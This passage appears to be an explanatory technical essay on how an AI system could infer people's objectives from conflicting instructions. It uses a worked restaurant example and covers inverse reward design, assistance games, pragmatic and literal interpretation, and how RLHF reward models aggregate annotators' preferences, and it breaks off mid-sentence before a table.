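# Inferring hidden objectives when several people give an AI system conflicting instructions

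## The problem: one assistant and several people with different goals

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say or do. It matters in artificial intelligence because people seldom state their goals in full, and a system that follows instructions literally can produce results its user never wanted. Researchers have therefore designed assistants that treat an instruction as evidence about a person's goal and assign a probability to each goal the person might have. Most of this work assumes one person and one assistant, but the inference changes when several people with different goals instruct the same assistant.

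Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that must pick one of three options, such as restaurants for a dinner together. The numbers are the value of each option to each person.

| Option | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ana says "do A" and Ben says "do C". Each has named a favourite, and neither has mentioned B, which has the largest total value, 0.8 against 0.6 for A or C. Adding their values assumes that a point for Ana counts the same as a point for Ben. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) puts people on a common scale by assuming that each person's values add up to 1, as they do here. B is also better for both Ana and Ben than a coin toss between their requests, a comparison that doesn't require adding their values together. The toss gives each of them 0.3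 on average, while B gives each of them 0.4 for certain.

But the assistant receives only the two instructions, not the table. Suppose Ana instead valued A at 1 and the other options at 0, and Ben valued C at 1 and the others at 0. They would give exactly the same instructions, but B would be the worst of the three options, with a sum of 0.

People already share assistants in this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of the company's assistant, Claude, for the workplace messaging service Slack. Each channel has one Claude, and anyone in the channel can give it tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested using a shared chat to find a restaurant that suits everyone's tastes. The company began winding the feature down in July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. But the data used to train the underlying models normally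 has a single user role, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026). The interfaces they tested also had no separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages into one role, with names attached.

In the literature, a principal is a person whose instructions an assistant receives and on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from economics, where an employer is the principal and an employee the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, applies the term to Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the end users. Ana and Ben are principals of the same kind with equal standing, so the assistant can't settle a conflict between them by deferring to the one with higher rank.

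### Ambiguity and conflict

An instruction is ambiguous when several objectives could have produced it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot that hears "Do not go into the water". Standing still would obey the instruction, but the robot can rule out that reading because someone who wanted it to stay put would probably have said so instead. The instruction still doesn't specify which dry route to take or how close to the water the robot may go. If ten people gave this instruction and all meant the same thing by it, it would be just as ambiguous, even though they agreed.

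Instructions conflict when no action satisfies all of them. In a scenario from Yang and colleagues, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model and a company-wide announcement of the halt, while an engineer asks for development to continue. Neither request needs much interpreting, but the assistant cannot carry out both. Under the test's rule, the higher authority prevails.

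Ana and Ben have both problems. They cannot eat one dinner at both A and C, and their instructions do not show how much either of them values B. The two problems need different remedies. Asking "how much would you mind B?" reduces the ambiguity but does not remove the conflict, because even an assistant that could read the whole table would need someone to supply a rule for choosing among the rows. A rule would not resolve the ambiguity, though, because an assistant told to maximise the sum could not tell from the two instructions alone whether B is the best option or the worst.

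### From an instruction to a belief

A person's reward function, or objective, gives each outcome a number for how good it is for that person. Ana's reward function r has r(A) = 0.6, r(B) = 0.4 and r(C) = 0. A policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation. The assistant has a single decision to make, so its policy is three probabilities, one for each restaurant. Ana's policy is the probabilities with which she says "do A", "do B" or "do C".

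Before Ana says anything, the assistant has a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function she might have. It also needs an observation model, which is the probability it assumes that a person with a given objective would give a particular instruction. After hearing her, it revises the prior into a posterior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning even when someone has written out a complete objective, and treats that objective as an observation about what its author wants.

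Bayes' rule connects these pieces. The posterior probability of an objective is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that someone with that objective would have given this instruction. In symbols, with m for the instruction,

P(r | m) = P(m | r) × P(r) / Σ P(m | r′) × P(r′)

where the sum runs over every candidate objective r′ and makes the results add up to 1.

The remaining term, P(m | r), requires a model of how people choose. If Ana were perfectly reliable, she would always name A. Real people get distracted and misjudge things, but they tend to make small mistakes more often than large ones. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 the person chooses at random,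 and as β grows their choices approach perfect reliability.

For Ana with β = 5 the three weights are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 for A, exp(2) ≈ 7.4 for B and exp(0) = 1 for C. They total about 28.5. Dividing each weight by the total gives

- "do A": 0.71
- "do B": 0.26
- "do C": 0.04

which add up to 1 apart from rounding. At β = 20 she would name A about 98 per cent of the time.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the Boltzmann model to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959 and counts it among the most widely used descriptions of imperfect decision-making. Jeon and colleagues offer one derivation of its exponential form. If all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

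Under this formula, Ana names A about 2.7 times as often as B, because exp(5 × 0.2) ≈ 2.7, and this ratio is the same whether or not C is available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions this independence as one of the model's attractions, but points out that the model is only one plausible account of noisy choice. In random-utility models, for instance, people maximise perfectly over values that have shifted at random. The paper also objects, more fundamentally, that human motivation does not reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions. If that is right, even a good estimate of r leaves out part of what motivates Ana.

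The assistant now applies Bayes' rule to "do A". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it considers three objectives Ana might have and initially treats them as equally likely.

| Candidate values for A, B, C | Prior | Probability of "do A" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 (Ana's real values) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

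Ana's instruction has nearly ruled out the third candidate, but the assistant has learned very little about how she feels about B. It now leans slightly towards the view that B is worthless to her, because a person who cares only about A is even more likely to ask for A.

Suppose the assistant treats Ben the same way, with the mirror-image candidates, and then adds up the average value of each restaurant under its two posteriors. A and C score about 0.83 each, and B scores about 0.34, so the assistant picks A or C even though B is the better option. The calculation is correct, but the prior gave as much weight to an Ana who cares only for A as to the real Ana, and her instruction could not correct that.

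Observing more choices does not necessarily help an assistant find the option with the best total. Fickinger and colleagues study a robot that lets people choose for a number of rounds and then commits to one option. With one person who chooses perfectly, the robot loses nothing by committing to that person's favourite. With several such people, its loss relative to the option with the best total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if Ana and Ben never make mistakes, Ana names A every time and Ben names C every time. A robot that then commits to A or C loses 0.2 in every later round. To maximise the total, it would need to know their second choices, which people in this setting never reveal.

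How much an instruction conveys therefore depends on what else the person could have said. Ana could choose from only three sentences, one for each option. If she could also have said "A, but B is nearly as good", the second row of the table would have lost most of its probability.

### What the belief is about

With one person, the posterior clearly describes that person's objective. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model assistance as a game in which the person's objective exists before the robot does anything. The person and the robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows how it depends on their actions. They prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current situation and its posterior over the objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also has one human who knows the goal and a robot that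 updates its beliefs after each human action.

Ana and Ben each have an objective, and the assistant could hold probabilities over each, but there may be no single "true objective" for it to infer from both of them. It still has to act on some combination of the two. It could use the sum, but neither Ana nor Ben has the sum as an objective, and observing them could not show that adding is the correct way to combine their interests. Even if the assistant were certain of every number in the first table, it would have no fact from which to determine whether it should aim for 0.8 in total.

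The 2016 paper described groups with competing objectives as an interesting extension and left them for future work. Fickinger and colleagues studied this case as a multi-principal assistance game, in which one robot serves several people who each have a separate payoff. They assume a rule for combining the payoffs and ask whether the robot can learn enough to apply it. Jeon and colleagues use a single reward function in their own model, but they acknowledge that most systems have several stakeholders and call ethical preference aggregation an open problem.

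The single-person theory rests on four assumptions. First, the person has one objective and knows what it is. Second, the person chooses roughly rationally, in the Boltzmann sense or something close to it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) warns that if the model fails to explain behaviour even when researchers know the reward, nobody can infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. Third, the person is honest. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, find that existing methods assume honesty, and they consider this unsafe once the assistant also serves other people. Fourth, the person and the assistant share the same beliefs about the world, so "do A" reflects what Ana wants and not a mistaken belief about what she will get at A.

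## Reading one person's instruction as evidence

People usually write instructions with particular situations in mind, and an instruction that works well in those situations can fail in others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it simply maximises her reward function, because she never thought to penalise lava.

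Alice's instruction is a proxy reward, which is the objective a person states and may differ from the one they have. Inverse reward design is the task of inferring the intended objective from the proxy, given the situations the person had in mind when stating it.

### From a proxy to a posterior

Alice has a true reward function r, and she has a training environment in mind. Each proxy r̃ that she could write would make the robot behave in a certain way in that environment, and the behaviour would have some value to her. Call that value V(r, r̃). The robot plans its behaviour with the proxy, but Alice judges the result by her true reward. The observation model assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy the better its results are for her:

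P(r̃ | r) = exp(β × V(r, r̃)) / Z(r)

This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to the choice of a proxy. Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × V(r, r̃)) / Z(r)

Z(r) is the sum of exp(β × V(r, r̃′)) over every proxy r̃′ that Alice could have written. The robot cannot leave it out, because its value differs between candidates r. Without it, a reward function that gave every path a high score would seem to explain any proxy well.

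Z(r) also takes the most computation. For each term, the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out how it would behave under that proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. But the robot can reuse its plans. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) store the behaviour that each proxy produces and score it under each candidate reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up the terms for a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over the paths the robot could take:

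P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r) × [exp(V(r, r̃)) / Σ exp(r(path))]^β

In this version, the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training and treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. It then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The better Alice is at designing rewards, the larger β is and the more concentrated the robot's posterior becomes.

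A small map with made-up numbers shows what the robot learns. Each dirt cell costs Alice 1 point. The robot doesn't know whether a grass cell costs her 1 point or 5, or whether a lava cell costs her 10 points or earns her 10. It starts out treating both values for each terrain as equally likely. The training map has a five-cell dirt path and a three-cell grass shortcut, but no lava. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt.

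If the penalty for grass were 1 point, the dirt path would be worth −5 to her and the shortcut −3. Suppose β = 1 and half of the proxies she could write lead to each path. The probability that she would write one leading to the dirt path is then exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−3)), or about 0.12. If the penalty were 5 points, the shortcut would be worth −15, and she would almost certainly write a proxy that avoids it. The robot therefore raises its probability that the penalty is 5 points from 0.5 to 0.89.

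Neither training path crosses lava, so Alice's proxy is equally likely whether lava is worth −10 or +10 points to her, and the AI system's odds between the two stay even. This holds whatever value the proxy gives lava.

The same reasoning changes what the assistant can infer about Ana from "do A". The earlier calculation, with posteriors of 0.41 for her real values and 0.57 for caring only about A, assumed that she had all three restaurants in mind. Suppose she had thought only of A and C. With β = 5, someone with her real values would choose A over C with probability 0.95, and someone who cares only about A would with probability 0.99. The posteriors become 0.48 and 0.50, so her instruction is almost no evidence of how she feels about B. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she considered B, it treats her not mentioning B as a sign that she dislikes it.

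### What caution adds

A robot with a good posterior can still enter the lava. Suppose the new map has a direct path with two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour of five dirt cells. The average value of lava under the posterior is 0, so the direct path scores −2 on average and the detour −5. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct path. Maximising expected reward over a posterior is the same as planning with the average reward function, so the robot's uncertainty about lava has no effect on its choice.

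Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case. The robot draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and picks the path whose lowest score under them is highest. It takes the detour, which is certain to score −5, because the direct path could score −12.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the programmers happen to encode an option so that it scores zero under every reward function, the robot will choose it unless some other option beats zero under all of them. The researchers got the best results by measuring each path against the robot's average behaviour in training. Whatever the reference point, the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones. If lava in the example earned 10 points, the cautious robot would take a path worth −5 instead of one worth 8.

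They tested the whole method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava cell. There were four versions:

- The robot could identify each terrain directly, but the proxy came from a map without lava.
- The robot had two sensors that agreed during training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
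- The robot received only 50 numbers describing each cell. The researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 sample cells of dirt, grass and target.
- The robot received the same numbers, but the proxy used the output of a classifier that had never seen lava.

In the first three versions, the robot using inverse reward design avoided lava much better than a robot that followed the proxy literally. Every method did considerably worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target. The researchers drew the proxies at random or set them by hand, so these experiments did not test whether the model correctly describes how real designers choose proxies.

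Acting cautiously also doesn't tell the system what a person wants. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who adjusts the objective of a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. No overnight flight was a strong option while she was adjusting it, so the objective she settled on, her proxy, doesn't show whether she would pay extra to avoid one. They propose asking her to choose among small sets of proxies.

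### The assistance game

Inverse reward design begins after Alice has finished writing. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, by contrast, the person and the AI system can respond to each other's actions. They share a payoff that only the person knows. Both know the prior from which the person's reward function is drawn, and both observe every action. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected total payoff.

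The robot aims to increase the person's reward without adopting the person's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that this person wants coffee, without trying to get coffee for itself.

Teaching and learning bring reward only because a better-informed robot obtains more for both players, and the person will sometimes accept a small loss to teach it. In one example from the paper, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works without supervision and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

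Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot would then estimate θ at 0.25, the middle of the range in which staples are better, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot estimates θ at 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Making one of each is better whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

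This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which normally assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. The paper compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who only sought reward went to the best spot and stayed there, while one who chose an informative path visited other good areas too. Robots that learned from informative paths lost less reward afterwards, and they did best when they assumed a moderate β. If β is near zero, the robot learns almost nothing from the demonstration. If β is very high, many reward functions predict the same path, so the person can't show which one is right.

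### Turning the game into a planning problem

Finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard in general when several players each have private information. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is the person's reward function, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that one imaginary coordinator can replace both players. The coordinator sees only public information, tells the robot what to do, and gives the person a rule that specifies an action for each reward function they might have.

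This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the situation, in this case the person's reward function. It is hard to solve because the number of rules the coordinator could give the person grows exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything. Their method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational.

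A simpler approach is to fix a model of the person in advance. The robot then treats the person as part of its environment, with a hidden reward function and a known rule for how that function produces actions. It no longer has to work out the person's policy, only its own best response, which is again the solution to a POMDP. Every human action is evidence about the hidden reward function.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier work had considered fewer than 20. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, mostly learned to do nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a network to predict the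 plan and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to search for good moves. It built about 27 per cent of each house and cut the simulated person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

The results depended on how the researchers modeled the person. Models that only pursued reward, including one close to Boltzmann rationality, predicted real players badly and built much faster than they did. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players. Participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke a wrongly placed block, the assistant often removed similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, treating chat messages as actions and hiding the goal from the assistant.

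### Actions as messages

A person who knows that the robot is learning may choose actions to reveal their objective. Researchers call such a person pedagogic. They call a robot pragmatic if it allows for this when interpreting the person's actions, and literal if it assumes that the person is only trying to do the task.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combined pedagogic behaviour with Boltzmann rationality. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, given what the robot will infer from it. The robot uses the same formula as its observation model. Q depends on how the robot updates its beliefs, and the update depends on Q, so a solution has to satisfy both equations at once.

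In their kitchen example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent with literal inference. At β = 1 the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, because very noisy actions reveal little about what the person wants. These figures were calculated for simulated people who follow the model exactly.

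There can be more than one solution. If a person presses a blue button to request a red object, and the robot expects this, the arrangement works as well as using a red button. The person and the robot still have to settle on the same convention, and the equations do not determine how.

In 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identified a class of games in which this reasoning is easy to carry out. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape should place their block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape can choose either position, so a block at the side is twice as likely to come from someone who wants the wide shape.

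Suppose the robot begins with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot raises this to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 0.33. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top. A person who wants the wide shape cannot prevent this with any move. Having the robot assume that the person is more rational doesn't help, because 0.33 is already the value for a perfectly rational person.

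A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape would put the block on top, because that move cannot be mistaken for a step toward the wide shape. A block at the side can then only mean the wide shape, so a pragmatic robot becomes certain of the person's goal after one move. The person has to imagine a robot that occasionally errs to derive this convention. With a perfectly reliable literal robot, either move would produce the tall shape, and the person would have no reason to prefer one.

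The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning gives optimal play when every goal has actions that identify it and taking those actions loses no reward. The computing time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The theorem does not cover games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

Pragmatic reading carries a risk if the person isn't teaching. The chances of building the right shape in the block example, with a prior of 0.2, are as follows.

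| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this ordering holds in every game with a common payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. Then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one is therefore safer than the reverse.

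Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous. Half of them knew that a learner would watch and that the learner's points would be added to their own. Even from this half's demonstrations, the pragmatic robot inferred the dangerous colours slightly less accurately than the literal one, although the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, this is true for people who know the convention, since they can obtain either shape, but people who don't know it get the wrong shape 40 per cent of the time.

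### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

What a person wants can also change from day to day. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the person has a new preference each round. The person sees the preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no shared language, so they must learn what each action means while trying to earn reward.

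The paper measures their success by assistance regret, the gap between what they earn and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Its algorithms are efficient and, in the long run, guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of that best total. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below this level grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only like T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

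No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty is that a person with few signals must choose which responses to make available. Suppose a diner has six possible moods but only two signals, and the assistant can offer three menus. Menu X suits moods 1 to 4, Y suits 1, 2 and 5, and Z suits 3, 4 and 6. If the diner starts with X, which suits the most moods, adding either Y or Z brings the total to only five, whereas Y and Z together cover all six. This is a maximum-coverage problem, and earlier work had shown that beating 1 − 1/e is intractable for such problems in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any such problem can be translated into an assistance game, so the same limit applies there. The 63 per cent guarantee is achievable because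 each added response helps less as the others cover more of the person's preferences.

The limit applies even though the two players want the same thing. The guarantee also assumes that the person follows a prescribed algorithm and that the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. If preferences could depend on earlier play, the pair's loss per round may never shrink. With three preferences and two signals, for example, that loss can be at least one sixth of a point, where a correct response earns one point.

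### Where the single payoff enters

Each of these derivations contains a step that depends on having one person and one payoff.

| Result | The step that needs one person and one payoff |
|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | In V(r, r̃), one person's proxy alone determines the behaviour, and the same person's reward function gives its value |
| Reduction to a POMDP | The coordinator maximises a single expected total, and only one player has private information |
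| Teaching with paperclips and staples | The person gives up 0.02 because the robot's extra production counts fully as their own gain |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic solution | The same Q appears in the person's choice and in the robot's |
| Ranking of literal and pragmatic robots | The middle inequality treats an improvement for the person as an improvement in the common payoff |
| One-round solution | Neither player can gain by deviating, because their strategies already reach the highest possible common payoff |
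| Learning over many rounds | The algorithm pairs each assistant policy with the human policy that is best for the shared reward |

In inverse reward design, the difficulty arises when Ana and Ben each submit a proxy. The assistant's behaviour then depends on both proxies and how it combines them, so V no longer depends only on Ana's proxy and her reward function.

The middle inequality fails in a different way. Suppose the assistant tries to maximise the total payoff and is about to choose B, which gives Ana 0.4 and the pair 0.8. If Ana can say something that makes it choose A, her payoff rises to 0.6 but the total falls to 0.6. By contrast, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a single person in an assistance game has no incentive to lie, because the person and the robot in their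 model share one utility function and misleading the robot would hurt the person too.

The assistant also needs less information when it has only one person's payoff to consider. If Ana is dining alone, the instruction "do A" is enough, because A is best for her whether she values B at 0.4 or at 0. If Ben joins her, how much she values B matters because the assistant has to consider his payoff too.

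## One shared objective or one for each person

If Ana tells an assistant to do A and Ben tells it to do C, there may be one right answer that at least one of them has missed, or each may have asked for what suits them best. These two explanations correspond to different statistical models, and the assistant's decision can depend on which model it uses.

### Two models of the same instructions

The shared model assumes that a single reward function r lies behind every instruction and that people report on it with some noise. If their errors are independent, the assistant multiplies the likelihoods of the n instructions it has received:

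P(r | m₁, …, mₙ) ∝ P(r) × P(m₁ | r) × … × P(mₙ | r)

The separate model gives person i their own reward function rᵢ, and only that person's instructions count as evidence about it:

P(rᵢ | mᵢ) ∝ P(rᵢ) × P(mᵢ | rᵢ)

The assistant then has one posterior per person and needs a rule for combining them. The shared model seems to avoid that step because it produces a single posterior that the assistant can act on directly.

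Both models are special cases of a more general formula:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | m₁, …, mₙ) ∝ P(r₁, …, rₙ) × P(m₁ | r₁) × … × P(mₙ | rₙ)

The shared and separate models differ in their prior P(r₁, …, rₙ). The shared model's prior rules out any difference between people's reward functions, while the separate model's prior treats them as unrelated. A prior can also lie between these extremes and assume that people resemble one another, so that learning about Ana changes the assistant's expectations about Ben without fully determining them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes this intermediate approach, treating people as draws from an unknown population and trying to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons.

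### When multiplying is justified

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the shared formula for a single designer. Tuning one reward function for several environments is frustrating, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment can spoil it in another. They let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and treated every proxy as evidence about the same true reward. With r̃ᵢ for the proxy written for environment Mᵢ, the posterior is

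P(r | r̃₁, …, r̃ₙ) ∝ P(r) × P(r̃₁ | r, M₁) × … × P(r̃ₙ | r, Mₙ)

where each likelihood comes from inverse reward design. In user studies with grid maps and a robot arm, this took people 51 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all environments together. The robot also lost 70 per cent less reward in new environments. In the grid study, the researchers showed participants the path that a known reward function produced and asked them to reproduce it, so all the proxies really did have one target.

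The product is correct only if the proxies are conditionally independent, meaning that for someone who already knew the true reward, seeing one proxy would not help to predict another. Ratner and colleagues call this a reasonable simplifying assumption, and it is plausible for a designer who looks at one map at a time, since misjudging a penalty on one map need not cause a mistake on another. It could still fail if the designer habitually sets penalties too low, because the same mistake would recur on every map and the formula would count the repeats as agreement between independent proxies.

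Colleagues who talk to each other are a much harder case. Suppose a third colleague, Cara, asks for A because Ana recommended it at lunch. The correct expression for two messages is

P(m₁, m₂ | r) = P(m₁ | r) × P(m₂ | m₁, r)

If Cara would have copied Ana whatever the true objective was, the second factor is 1 for every r and her message adds no information. An assistant that assumes independence would wrongly count it as separate evidence. Ana's and Ben's messages might also be dependent, either because both read the same review or because Ben asked for C more firmly after hearing what Ana wanted.

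### What repetition does

The running example shows how the shared model behaves when people have different goals. Suppose β = 5 and the assistant initially considers three objectives equally likely: Ana's, Ben's, and a mild one that values the options at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Candidate values for A, B, C | Probability of "do A" | Probability of "do C" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
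| 0.6, 0.4, 0 (Ana's) | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.6 (Ben's) | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 (mild) | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.075 | 0.60 |

The mild objective gets 60 per cent of the posterior probability even though nobody holds it. Ana's objective makes "do C" very unlikely and Ben's makes "do A" very unlikely, while someone with mild preferences could easily say either.

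The assistant now picks B, which happens to be the best choice for Ana and Ben. The mild objective is the average of their two objectives, but the assistant did not find it by averaging them. It would still pick B if Ana cared only about A and Ben only about C.

Without the mild candidate, the posterior is split evenly between Ana's objective and Ben's. Suppose Ana then says "do A" once more. That sentence is exp(5 × 0.6) ≈ 20 times as likely under her objective as under Ben's, so the odds become about 20 to 1 in her favour. Before she repeated herself, the average values of A, B and C under the posterior were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the assistant would have chosen B. Afterwards they are 0.57, 0.40 and 0.03, so it chooses A. With the mild candidate included, the assistant still switches to A, but by a smaller margin, since A averages 0.43 and B averages 0.40.

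The separate model responds differently. Using the same three candidates for each person, Ana's repetition raises the assistant's probability for her real values from 0.70 to 0.87 and leaves its beliefs about Ben alone. The estimated total for A rises from 0.60 to 0.66, while B stays at 0.80. However often she repeats herself, A cannot get above about 0.70, because she can only make the assistant surer of what she wants. (All three candidates value B at 0.4, so this comparison leaves out the uncertainty about B.)

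The shared model therefore gives weight to each message, so a person who sends five has more influence than a person who sends one. Emphasis can have the same effect. Suppose Ana speaks only once, but so emphatically that the assistant doubles its β for her. With only her objective and Ben's on the list, the odds are again 20 to 1, as if she had spoken twice. A colleague who is busy or polite loses influence for reasons unrelated to what they want.

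An assistant could give repeated messages less weight. If it assumes that half of all second messages merely echo the first, Ana's repeat moves the odds from even to only about 1.6 to 1. This corrects the double counting, but the assistant still assumes that Ana and Ben have one goal.

Another variant, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes in a review of the statistics of preference data, keeps one reward function but gives each person their own β. That makes sense if people differ in care or expertise. If they differ in goals, it can treat disagreement as error. Once the assistant has settled on Ana's objective, the β that best fits Ben's "do C" is 0, which would mean he chooses at random.

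### What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Developers apply the shared model on a large scale when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses the annotators prefer. Further training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options.

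The reward model does not receive the annotators' identities. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this approach makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports annotator agreement rates of only 63 to 73 per cent for three well-known datasets and attributes most of the disagreement to real differences in preference.

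Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single reward model trained on such data ranks options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen option. The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give each option any score.

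Halpern and colleagues prove that an option that wins more often must have a higher score. If the model predicted too few wins for an option, raising that option's score would improve the fit, so the predicted and observed average win rates are equal at the best fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a higher observed win rate requires a higher score.

If Ana and Ben never make mistakes, Ana ranks the options A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, so all three options have a Borda count of 0.5 and the reward model cannot rank them. With Boltzmann noise at β = 5, the probabilities are as follows.

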